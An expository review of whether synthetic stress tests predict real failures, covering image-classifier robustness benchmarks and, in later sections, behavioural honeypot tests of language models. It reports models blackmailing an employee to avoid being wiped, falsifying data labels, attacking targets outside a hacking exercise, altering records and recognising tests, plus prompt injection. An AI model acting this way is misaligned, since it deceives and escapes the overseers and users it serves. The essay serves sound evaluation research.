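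Language models have made the problem harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that even robustness to small image perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, although the task is precisely defined. An error is a wrong label, the adversary can change each pixel only slightly, and a search can follow the gradient. Researchers testing whether a language model can produce harmful text have no formal definition of harm and no natural limit on the inputs. Gradients are also much less useful because text is made of discrete symbols, and people were still better than automated searches at finding inputs that make a model fail. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still fail wherever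 the judge is wrong.

Independent re-evaluation, which exposed many weak tests of image classifiers, may also become rarer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that later adaptive tests overturned, but argues that this pattern is unlikely to continue for language models because attacks on them take much more time and computing. If so, fewer published refutations would not mean that defences had improved. Automation could make re-evaluation easier. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost* cites work that uses language-model agents to design attacks.

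*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most security evaluations of AI agents, which act through software tools as well as answering questions, still use one fixed attack strategy. It also reports that defences usually do worse when the attacker can observe the system and adjust. Most evaluations also leave out how often a defence blocks legitimate actions. The survey gives the example of a defence that stops 95 percent of attacks but flags 40 percent of legitimate behaviour. If one action in 1,000 is an attack, that defence would raise about 400 false alarms for every attack it stops.

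Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case. They also consider the view that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, where fuzzy results are unavoidable, and they agree that a vague definition of harm can be good enough to demonstrate a real vulnerability. To measure progress, however, they recommend narrow, formal problems like those based on small image perturbations, such as attacks that can add only a limited amount of text to a harmful request. Resisting such attacks would not make a model safe, but researchers could at least tell which defence resisted them better.

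## Whether synthetic stresses predict natural ones

Until the late 1970s, statisticians judged robust estimators mostly by mathematics and simulated data. Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, compared eleven estimators on twenty historical data sets from attempts to measure the sun's parallax (which gives its distance) in 1761, the density of the earth in 1798 and the speed of light around 1880. He checked how close each estimator came to the modern values of these constants, which are far more precise. Light trimming, which drops a few extreme values before averaging, helped a little. The plain mean compared well with many of the newer robust proposals.

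The simulations could still be right. In Tukey's model, the mean does nearly as well as anything else when few observations are bad and the bad ones are only moderately noisy. Stigler's measurements may have been like that. His result suggests that a simulation with heavy contamination would have been a poor guide to these data. It is much weaker evidence about hospital records full of typing errors, because his data all came from scientists carefully measuring three constants.

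Real measurements can also have a systematic error, which simulations of noisy data often leave out. If an instrument reads too high, every measurement shifts the same way, and no estimator of the centre can correct for it. With a systematic error of $b$ and a variance of $V$ per observation, the expected squared error of an estimate from $n$ observations is $b^2+V/n$. Suppose there are 20 observations, the systematic error is 0.5, and $V$ is 1 for the mean and 0.7 for a robust estimator. The expected squared errors are 0.300 and 0.285, a difference of 5 percent. A simulation without the systematic error would show a difference of 30 percent. Simulations can also fail to reproduce a problem, as when Zhan and colleagues' own generated data lacked the peak in variance between runs.

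### Separating robustness from accuracy

Researchers in image classification have asked Stigler's question on a much larger scale, but they first had to decide what a synthetic test should predict. A classifier that is more accurate on ordinary photographs is usually more accurate on unfamiliar ones too, so a high score under a shift may only reflect high ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each classifier with a baseline $\beta(x)$, the accuracy under the shift that one would expect from a standard classifier with ordinary accuracy $x$. They estimate it by fitting a line to the scores of classifiers trained without any special robustness technique. If $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy under the shift, the effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is

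$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Relative robustness measures what a technique does to a particular classifier. If the technique turns $f$ into $f'$, then

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Taori and colleagues give an example in which classifier A scores 80 percent on the ordinary test and 75 percent under the shift, and classifier B scores 90 and 76. Their example has no baseline, so the table below assumes $\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=\operatorname{logit}x-0.5$, where $\operatorname{logit}x=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$. They also fit their line on the logit scale.

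| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy under the shift | 75% | 76% |
| Drop | 5 points | 14 points |
| Baseline for that ordinary accuracy | 70.8% | 84.5% |
| Effective robustness | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

A is more robust, but B is still the better choice for classifying the shifted images because it gets more of them right. If a training technique had turned B into A, it would have raised effective robustness by 12.7 points, but its relative robustness would have been −1 point. Taori and colleagues therefore count a technique as useful only if both measures are positive.

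The raw drop is a poor substitute for effective robustness. On this baseline, a standard classifier loses 9.2 points if its ordinary accuracy is 80 percent but only 5.5 points if it is 90 percent. A method that only raised ordinary accuracy would therefore shrink the drop.

### A comparison of 204 classifiers

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, about 100 times as much testing as in earlier work. The classifiers included 78 standard networks, 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet provides. The conditions included corruptions, small adversarial perturbations and seven natural shifts.

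For the standard networks, ordinary accuracy almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' new photographs. Most of the robustness techniques left networks close to the line relating the two accuracies. Among the non-standard networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and at −0.05 with robustness to small adversarial perturbations. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 percent of the variance, so effective robustness to corruptions gave very little information about effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

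These correlations may be low because the synthetic tests measure the wrong thing, or because there was little natural robustness for any test to predict. Among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, even the best were only about 2 points above the baseline on ImageNetV2. When nearly every network is equally robust, small measurement errors can hide a real relationship. The study is therefore better evidence that the techniques of the time didn't help on ImageNetV2 than that corruptions could never predict a natural shift.

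Taori and colleagues also found exceptions, mainly among networks trained on larger and more varied data. A network trained on 11,000 classes of image had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and one trained on a billion Instagram photographs had 1.5. More data did not always help, as a network trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the baseline. Training on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second of the original, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. The variety of the data may therefore matter more than the amount, although the subset experiment could not rule out a benefit from more data that appears only in datasets larger than ImageNet.

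Adversarial training did not help on new photographs, but it had mixed results on video and one clear success on artwork. Two of the natural tests use video and score a network on the worst frame among those just before and after a chosen frame, which look almost identical to a person. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points above the baseline on these tests. Their average relative robustness, calculated for ResNet-50 networks, was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so ordinary training would have given more correct answers even on the worst frames. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

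Some single corruptions predicted natural shifts better than the average over all of them. Brightness and Gaussian blur correlated more strongly than most with shifts such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Yet networks trained on brightened or blurred images did not become substantially more robust to those shifts. Resistance to blur apparently indicated broader robustness only in networks that had acquired it without training on blurred images. A synthetic test can therefore lose its predictive value once developers train on it.

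Later models made much larger gains on natural shifts. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet itself. It did far better on sketches, artwork and ObjectNet than ImageNet-trained networks with similar ordinary accuracy. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding about varied data, but what counts as a shift also depends on what a model was trained on. A drawing of a dog is unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, whereas CLIP's training data probably included many such drawings. The correlations from 2020 describe the networks of that time and could be quite different for a group that includes models like CLIP.

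### Synthetic tests that do predict

A synthetic stress can predict a natural one if it disturbs the features on which the models differ. For example, the classifiers from the discussion of underspecification weight two identical measurements differently depending on the seed. If the second sensor becomes noisy in use, a synthetic test that adds noise to the second measurement ranks the classifiers correctly, but adding the same noise to the first measurement reverses the ranking. A tester who doesn't know which sensor will become noisy has no reason to prefer either test.

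One response to this uncertainty is to use many different stresses. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six groups. They put two corruptions in the same group if training on either tended to protect against the same other corruptions. Blurs formed one group, for example, and changes in lighting another. Across 21 networks, robustness to two corruptions from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different groups, so a benchmark with five kinds of blur is largely measuring the same thing with each.

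They then drew 1,000 random benchmarks of each design and calculated how well each one predicted the networks' losses on five natural test sets.

| Synthetic benchmark | Average correlation with natural losses |
|---|---|
| 6 corruptions from 2 groups | 0.668 |
| 6 corruptions from 3 groups | 0.694 |
| 6 corruptions from 6 groups | 0.716 |
| 18 corruptions from 6 groups | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.702 |
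| ImageNet-P | 0.650 |

Six corruptions spread over all the groups predicted natural losses better than ImageNet-C did with fifteen. When Laugros and colleagues distributed 12 corruptions less evenly among the groups, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680. These differences are modest, however, and with only 21 networks, a single correlation of 0.75 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.47 to 0.89. Comparisons between benchmarks are more precise because they use the same networks, but another set of networks could still change the order. The order was already different on ImageNetV2, where the 18-corruption benchmarks had a correlation of 0.785, compared with 0.857 for ImageNet-C and 0.920 for ImageNet-P. Laugros and colleagues could not explain this exception.

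The correlation of 0.857 also looks hard to reconcile with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions and the same photographs. The two studies used different networks and slightly different corruptions, but they also predicted different things. Laugros and colleagues predicted the raw drop in accuracy, which tends to be smaller for more accurate networks under both corruptions and natural shifts. Ordinary accuracy could therefore explain part of their correlation. They say it was comparable across their networks, but these ranged from a small ResNet-18 to a very large network trained on extra data. Taori and colleagues removed the influence of ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-C may therefore be a good way to predict which of several assorted networks will lose the least accuracy on new photographs, but not whether a robustness technique will help.

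When testers know which natural shift to expect, they can imitate it directly. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this for medical images in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. Their generator encodes an X-ray, changes one recorded attribute, such as the make of scanner, and decodes the result. The aim is to show how the same patient's X-ray would have looked on a different scanner.

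The researchers trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one make of scanner, Philips or IDC, and tested them on real images from the other. They did the same with male and female patients, and with both attributes changed together. They trained nine classifiers on each training group, using three network designs with three seeds each. This gave 18 classifiers for a single attribute, which had two groups, and 36 for both attributes, which had four. They matched the real test images to the original ones by age and by the share of patients with pneumonia. For comparison, they also changed the contrast, brightness, gamma or sharpness of the original images, or blurred them.

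| Change between training and test | Correlation with real change in score: generated images | Correlation: best simple perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Patient's sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.44 |

Another experiment took nine classifiers trained to grade breast density on images from one mammography machine and tested them on images from three others. The correlation between predicted and real performance was 0.69. Tests on generated images predicted the direction of the change in 96 percent of cases but often understated its size. For one of the three machines, every simple perturbation gave a slightly closer estimate of the real change than the generated images did.

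Much of the 0.93 correlation may come from predicting whether performance rises or falls, rather than from ranking individual classifiers. Performance fell when classifiers moved to Philips images and rose when they moved to IDC images. A test that predicted only these two directions would produce a high correlation across all 18 classifiers, even if it ordered the nine in each group at random. Stammel and colleagues also report Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Of the 153 possible pairs, 81 include one classifier from each group. The reported $\tau$ is 0.49, slightly below the 0.53 (81/153) expected from a test that ordered all 81 of these pairs correctly and the other 72 at random.

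The scanner experiment provides good evidence that generated images can show which move will harm performance, but almost no evidence that they can pick the best classifier for a given scanner. The experiment on patients' sex gives stronger evidence of the second ability, because its value of 0.70 would be impossible unless the test also ordered classifiers within the groups better than chance.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the simple perturbations. Stammel and colleagues applied each at one fixed strength, whereas their generator had trained on images from the target scanners. The generator didn't need pneumonia labels for those images, which is useful for a hospital with a new scanner and few labelled cases, but it couldn't have imitated a scanner it had never seen. Laugros and colleagues' approach requires less knowledge of the natural shift, and its correlations are lower.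 The two studies measure different outcomes, so their correlations aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that a synthetic test predicts better when it changes the same features as the natural shift.

### When relying on the wrong cue still pays

A natural test may not match the claim any better than a synthetic one. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a classifier trained to detect collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients. The tube is a spurious cue, one that helps in the training data but can fail elsewhere. If the test images come from a second hospital where most patients with collapsed lungs also have tubes, the shift is natural, but the classifier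 can still pass.

Coloured digits make the problem easy to calculate. Suppose the shape of a digit indicates the right answer for 75 percent of images, and its colour does so for 85 percent of the training images. A classifier goes by colour on a random share $\lambda$ of images and by shape on the rest. Its ordinary accuracy is $0.75+0.10\lambda$. If colour indicates the right answer for a share $q$ of the shifted images, accuracy under the shift is $0.75+(q-0.75)\lambda$. Each extra point of ordinary accuracy therefore changes accuracy under the shift by

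$$\frac{q-0.75}{0.10}\ \text{points}.$$

| How often colour is right in the shifted test | Classifier using only shape | Classifier using only colour | Effect of one more point of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 80% | +0.5 points |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | none |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | −6.5 points |

In the first row, the shift makes colour less reliable, but a classifier that relies entirely on colour still gets the best score, so the test would reward the behaviour that a robustness claim is supposed to exclude. The last row resembles ColoredMNIST, a partly synthetic test built from handwritten digits. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version in which the relationship between colour and label is the reverse of the one in training, and standard methods that do well on the training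 conditions fail badly. An artificial test can therefore be a better check for reliance on spurious cues than a natural one.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) calls a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test reliance on spurious cues but its shift doesn't make that reliance harmful. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal the reliance. Models with higher ordinary accuracy usually also have higher accuracy under the shift, a pattern known as accuracy on the line, but this pattern disappears when the conditions hold. Similarly, the slope in the toy example is upward only while colour remains more reliable than shape. The paper also audits leading benchmarks and finds that most show accuracy on the line.

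This could explain a puzzling result in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which compared algorithms designed to cope with new kinds of data on seven collections of datasets. Ordinary training, done carefully, did as well as the best of them. The specialised algorithms might not work, or they might have had no chance to show an advantage on these tests, since ignoring a cue that still helps can only lower the score. If the tests were misspecified in this way, the result is weak evidence against the algorithms, though it doesn't support them either.

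Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that accuracy on the line can come from mixing different kinds of test image. Finding it on most natural benchmarks would therefore not establish that spurious cues seldom do much harm in practice, or that developers should concentrate on ordinary accuracy. Suppose that an extra point of ordinary accuracy brings 2 more points on half of the shifted images and 1 point less on the other half. The average over the whole test is a gain of half a point, which hides the harm. Salaudeen and colleagues searched for groups of related images on which higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy under the shift, and they report that such groups sometimes made up more than half of a standard test set.

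Such a search will find some groups by luck, especially small ones, so a group is convincing only if the pattern also appears in models that were not used in the search. Groups as large as half the test set are harder to dismiss as luck. The objection still partly holds for a developer who cares only about average performance on shifts like those in the benchmark, because ordinary accuracy does predict that average. It is much weaker for a hospital, where the untreated patients may be a small group and the most important one.

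### Rankings that carry over

Scores often fall on new data while the order of the models hardly changes. On one of the test sets that Recht and colleagues built, the 13 best networks lost between half a point and one point of top-5 accuracy, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among five guesses. Larger falls can leave the order intact too. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, by Shirali and Hardt, describes LAIONet, a new version of ImageNet made by selecting web images by their captions. ImageNet models do much worse on it. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to the fact that ImageNet's images were originally selected by appearance, which favoured stereotypical pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka count LAIONet among the cases in which rankings stayed stable.

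All these tests resemble ImageNet in some way. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) therefore built *ImageNot*, a dataset designed to differ from it. Like ImageNet, it has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, but the two datasets have no classes in common. Software chose the images by comparing their web captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart succeeded on 97 percent of images.

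They trained nine designs from scratch on the new data, from AlexNet (2012) to much more recent ones, giving each the same tuning budget. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 percent, compared with 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets. A random ordering would match once in 362,880 times. The best design's accuracy was about 1.5 times AlexNet's on both datasets.

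The designs were milestones from a decade of progress, and some were so far apart in accuracy that their order was easy to preserve. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. The similarity of the ratios also depends on the scale. From AlexNet to the best design, the error rate fell by about two thirds on ImageNet but only by about one third on ImageNot. The experiment is strong evidence that large design improvements carry over, but weaker evidence about small ones.

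Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every design on the new data, so the experiment tests whether progress in network design carries over, not whether a network trained on ImageNet remains accurate elsewhere. If an ImageNot class contained a spurious cue, the cue would appear in both the training and test images, and a network that used it would score higher. The rankings could therefore be stable on ImageNot even if the networks relied on spurious cues that their scores didn't reveal.

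| Pattern in the results | Claim it supports | Claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained designs keep their order on different data | A clearly better design will probably be better on other large image collections | A trained model stays accurate on new data |
| Higher ordinary accuracy brings higher accuracy under a shift | For this shift, the more accurate model is usually the better choice | The models do not rely on spurious cues |
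| Higher ordinary accuracy brings lower accuracy under a shift | Something that helps on ordinary data does harm here | Such shifts are common |
| A synthetic score predicts the loss under a natural shift | The test can help choose among similar models for that shift | The test would still work on models trained to pass it |

The stability of rankings is also limited outside image classification. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that language models are trained on different and mostly unknown data, so one may lead a benchmark because its training data included more material like the test. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the best ones.

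### Whether artificial images cause the failures

A model might fail a synthetic test because the images look artificial, in which case the failure would be weak evidence of how it handles real photographs. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) checked for this in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*. Language models raise a related problem, since they sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

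The procedure starts with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model proposes edits that add an object, alter the dragonfly's appearance or change the setting, and a filter removes captions with improbable wording. An image generator makes images from the remaining captions, and an object detector rejects those in which it can't find a dragonfly. The procedure then picks the remaining image on which a ResNet-50 has the highest loss and edits its caption again, for up to three rounds. Accuracy fell by about 45 percent across several classification benchmarks, including for models that weren't used to choose the images.

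As a control, Sivakumar and colleagues generated images from the unedited captions. No model lost more than 1 percent in accuracy, and some improved. This is good evidence that an artificial look alone doesn't make a classifier fail. Artificiality could still contribute to failures on the harder images, though. A plain picture of a dragonfly may be so easy to recognize that a classifier can tolerate flaws in it, and a complicated caption may cause the generator to draw the dragonfly badly.

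Sivakumar and colleagues' comparison of image generators suggests that such effects could matter. After one edit, four classifiers averaged 77.0 percent on images from one generator and 61.3 percent on images from another. After three edits, the averages were 24.0 and 21.3 percent. The researchers conclude that their results do not depend on the generator, which is fair for the overall decline but not for the scores after one edit. The 16-point gap there could come from flaws in the images, or from one generator making the added objects more prominent.

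A bigger concern is that a generated image may not contain the object it is labeled with. Seven people looked at 699 generated images, and the detector disagreed with them on 178. In 79 of these, it found the object where the people saw none. In the other 99, it missed an object they saw, so it accepted at most 600 images, and at least 13 percent of those lacked the object. The search makes this worse because it tends to pick images with a high loss, and a classifier will usually have a high loss on an image without the object. On ImageNet, about five images per original photograph remained after the first round. If each had an independent 13 percent chance of lacking the object, about half of these sets would contain at least one such image.

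Some of the other errors may also be reasonable answers. When the same edit was hardest for all six models used for selection, it was most often the addition of a hot-air balloon. ImageNet has a class for balloons, so a classifier that outputs "balloon" has named something in the picture, but the test counts that answer as wrong. Adding another object also lowered accuracy more than changing the main object's appearance or surroundings.

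Sivakumar and colleagues emphasise that their images are harder than existing collections. On the classes in ImageNet-A, for example, average accuracy was 22.6 percent after three edits, compared with 27.1 percent on ImageNet-A's own photographs. But difficulty does not show that the images predict natural failures, since noise strong enough to reduce every model to guessing would be harder still. To test whether they do, researchers could photograph some of the edited scenes, such as a dog in sunglasses on a beach, and check whether the same models fail on the real pictures.

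## Narrow synthetic tests of language model behaviour

Tests of language model behaviour are also artificial, but use text instead of images. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes extracts from one used at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In this test, a model works as an email agent with instructions to serve American interests. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can let the wipe go ahead, object through proper channels, or blackmail Kyle. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it offers a tempting way to misbehave.

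A behavioural stress test of this kind consists of written scenarios, a set of prompts that present them to the model, a grader (usually another language model with written criteria), and a rate of bad behaviour. If there are $K$ scenarios, and the grader marks $b_k$ of the $n$ responses to scenario $k$ as bad, the rate is

$$\hat r=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{b_k}{n}.$$

Kutasov and colleagues calculate their main score by averaging results from three honeypots, in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 22 percent.

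Sampling more responses gives a more precise estimate of how often a model misbehaves in the tested scenarios, but not in others. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes a test by the outside evaluator Apollo Research. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The 95 percent interval is narrow, from 0.10 to 0.27 percent, but it applies only to that task. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, the model falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

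Small changes in a test's wording can affect its result more than thousands of extra samples. For the same card, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they more explicitly ruled it out.

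### What a few questions can show

Researchers disagree about how many questions a study of emergent misalignment needs, in which narrow fine-tuning leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Some studies use only eight questions. Critics object that researchers chose these questions because they bring out the effect, which inflates the measured rate of harmful answers. Others reply that a single question can be enough. The critics are mostly concerned with how often the effect occurs, and the others with whether it occurs at all.

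Suppose a model fine-tuned on insecure code gives hateful answers to a question about gender roles in 30 of 100 samples, and the original model gives none. This shows that fine-tuning on insecure code can change a model's answers to questions unrelated to code, provided the hateful answers are coherent and don't simply repeat something from the training data. One clear case is enough to show that an effect can occur, so it doesn't matter that the researchers chose a question likely to reveal it.

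A claim that one model is more misaligned than another needs much more evidence. In the invented results below, both models have the same average over eight questions, but all of model A's bad answers come from a single question.

| Questions in the test | Model A: bad answers | Model B: bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 40% | 5% |
| Each of questions 2 to 8 | 0% | 5% |
| Average of all eight | 5% | 5% |
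| Average of questions 1 to 4 | 10% | 5% |
| Average of questions 5 to 8 | 0% | 5% |

A researcher who happened to use the first four questions would find A twice as misaligned as B, and one who used the last four would find A perfectly safe. If the questions are a random sample from a wider population, the variance of a model's average is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{K}+\frac{\overline{r(1-r)}}{Kn},$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of the true rates between questions and the bar denotes an average over questions. With 100 answers per question, sampling contributes a standard error of only 0.6 points to A's average. The choice of questions contributes about 5 points, as much as the average itself, and more answers to the same eight questions would not reduce it. When researchers have selected the questions for their high rates, even this formula is too optimistic, because the average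 is then biased as well as noisy.

More questions would improve the comparison but wouldn't settle what "more misaligned" means. One model might often give foolish, barely coherent malicious answers, while another gives clever malicious answers, but rarely. A single percentage ranks the first as worse, although the second may be more dangerous. It also hides how narrow the problem is, since a reader told that a model is "5 percent misaligned" will probably imagine B rather than A. Publishing the rate for each question would prevent that mistake.

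### Training on cases like the test

A low rate of bad behaviour on a test means less if developers have trained the model on similar material. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had trained before publishing the blackmail scenario. They had Claude write tens of thousands of honeypots structured like the test, and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses, filtered to keep only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation.

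The rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent, even though every example showed the right behaviour. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. In these responses the assistant more often explained why the bad action would be wrong, and the model learned much more from them.

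Their most efficient dataset did not closely resemble the test. In the dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, whereas in the honeypots the model itself has to act. Claude wrote the advice and then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why.

| Training data | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Bad behaviour on the three honeypots |
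|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, resisted with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models scored equally well on the honeypots but differed on a separate automated assessment that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on that assessment, and the model trained on advice did best overall. This is another case of underspecification, but here the models with equal test scores differ in their training data rather than their seed.

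Training a model on cases similar to a test also makes passing that test weaker evidence of good alignment. If 95 percent of well-aligned models pass, and such training raises the share of badly aligned models that pass from 10 to 90 percent, well-aligned models go from being 9.5 times as likely to pass as badly aligned ones to 1.06 times as likely. Kutasov and colleagues draw the same practical lesson, that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

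Their success with advice is also not fully independent of the honeypots, because they tried many datasets and compared them by honeypot score. This selected for the test even when the training examples looked nothing like it. They knew that having Claude revise its advice mattered, for example, because the honeypot rate was 19 percent without that step and about 1 percent with it. The separate assessment is therefore better evidence that the improvement is broad. Anthropic's released models provide some further support. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the honeypots.

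Another experiment used training documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these texts reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though they did not target the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues caution that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0 percent on their current tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere. In later tests across a wider range of simulated workplaces, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

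### When the effect fades with distance

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) measured how far the effect of training documents extends. Midtraining is a stage between a model's first training on general text and its later training on particular skills. The study compared three versions of a model the size of o4-mini. One was midtrained on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that choose the right action, another on 230,000 about AIs that choose the wrong action, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which could have hidden the effect of the documents.

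| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from which the documents were developed | Clear differences in the expected order: good documents, no documents, bad documents |
| Multiple-choice questions from a textbook on AI safety | A smaller difference |
| Seven tests of chat behaviour | Similar scores for good and bad documents on five tests, with the other two favouring opposite versions |
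| Tests of agents, including impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

A developer who used only the multiple-choice questions would conclude that good documents make a model better aligned, but the more realistic tests give almost no support for that. Each version came from a single run, and three equally good models would finish in the expected order one time in six by chance. The multiple-choice result is probably not luck, because it agrees with earlier experiments by Tice and colleagues. Small differences on the other tests are harder to interpret without more runs.

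The version with bad documents was a valuable control. On the chat tests, both kinds of document led to scores at least as good as those without documents, with substantial gains on the blackmail scenario and on a test of concern for human well-being. Had the researchers compared only good documents with none, they could have credited the good examples for these gains. But on the well-being test, the model given documents about badly behaved AIs scored higher than the one given good documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent, but that they may also have made the models better at recognising tests.

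These results seem to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' success with documents and stories. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also reports that synthetic documents substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents. Those documents discussed a specification of how the model itself should behave, and alignment training followed. OpenAI used fictional cases about other AIs, followed by training in reasoning alone. The OpenAI result is therefore good evidence against relying on that particular dataset and procedure, but weak evidence against midtraining in general. Good documents did help on blackmail, the one scenario that OpenAI and Kutasov and colleagues both tested.

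### Ten failures and no more

A developer can make it harder to train towards one test by using several tests and holding another back. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and invented facts. For each problem, the agents kept revising their methods to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks. They could see the scores but not the test questions.

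The score for one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 40 percent but a geometric mean of zero, so good results on some benchmarks can't make up for no progress on another.

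For all ten problems, the leading method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues also ran audits in which one language model invents new scenarios, converses with the model under test, and passes the conversation to a judge. The selected methods improved almost all of the audit results too. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their methods did not generalise, which supports using several.

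Some reserved tests were closer to the visible ones than others. For power seeking, the agents worked with some text-adventure games and the reserved test used other games from the same collection. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the reserved test used a different setting, with software tools, so the prompt injection result supports a broader claim than the power-seeking result. Chen and colleagues also used the reserved benchmark to choose which method to audit, so they treat the audits, which played no part in that choice, as the final test.

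Their title is much broader than their conclusion. They limit the results to problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and note that they optimised only ten. They call the evaluations "only proxies for deployment misalignment" and did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They are similarly careful about side effects. Their check on general ability would miss a fall smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten selected methods passed the check, but their scores for following instructions all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single fall was statistically significant, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall in all ten.

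In a further experiment, an agent spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its audit score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Because the agent was optimising the audit itself, this score is weaker evidence of broad improvement than the audits in the main experiments, where the agents had never seen the audit results.

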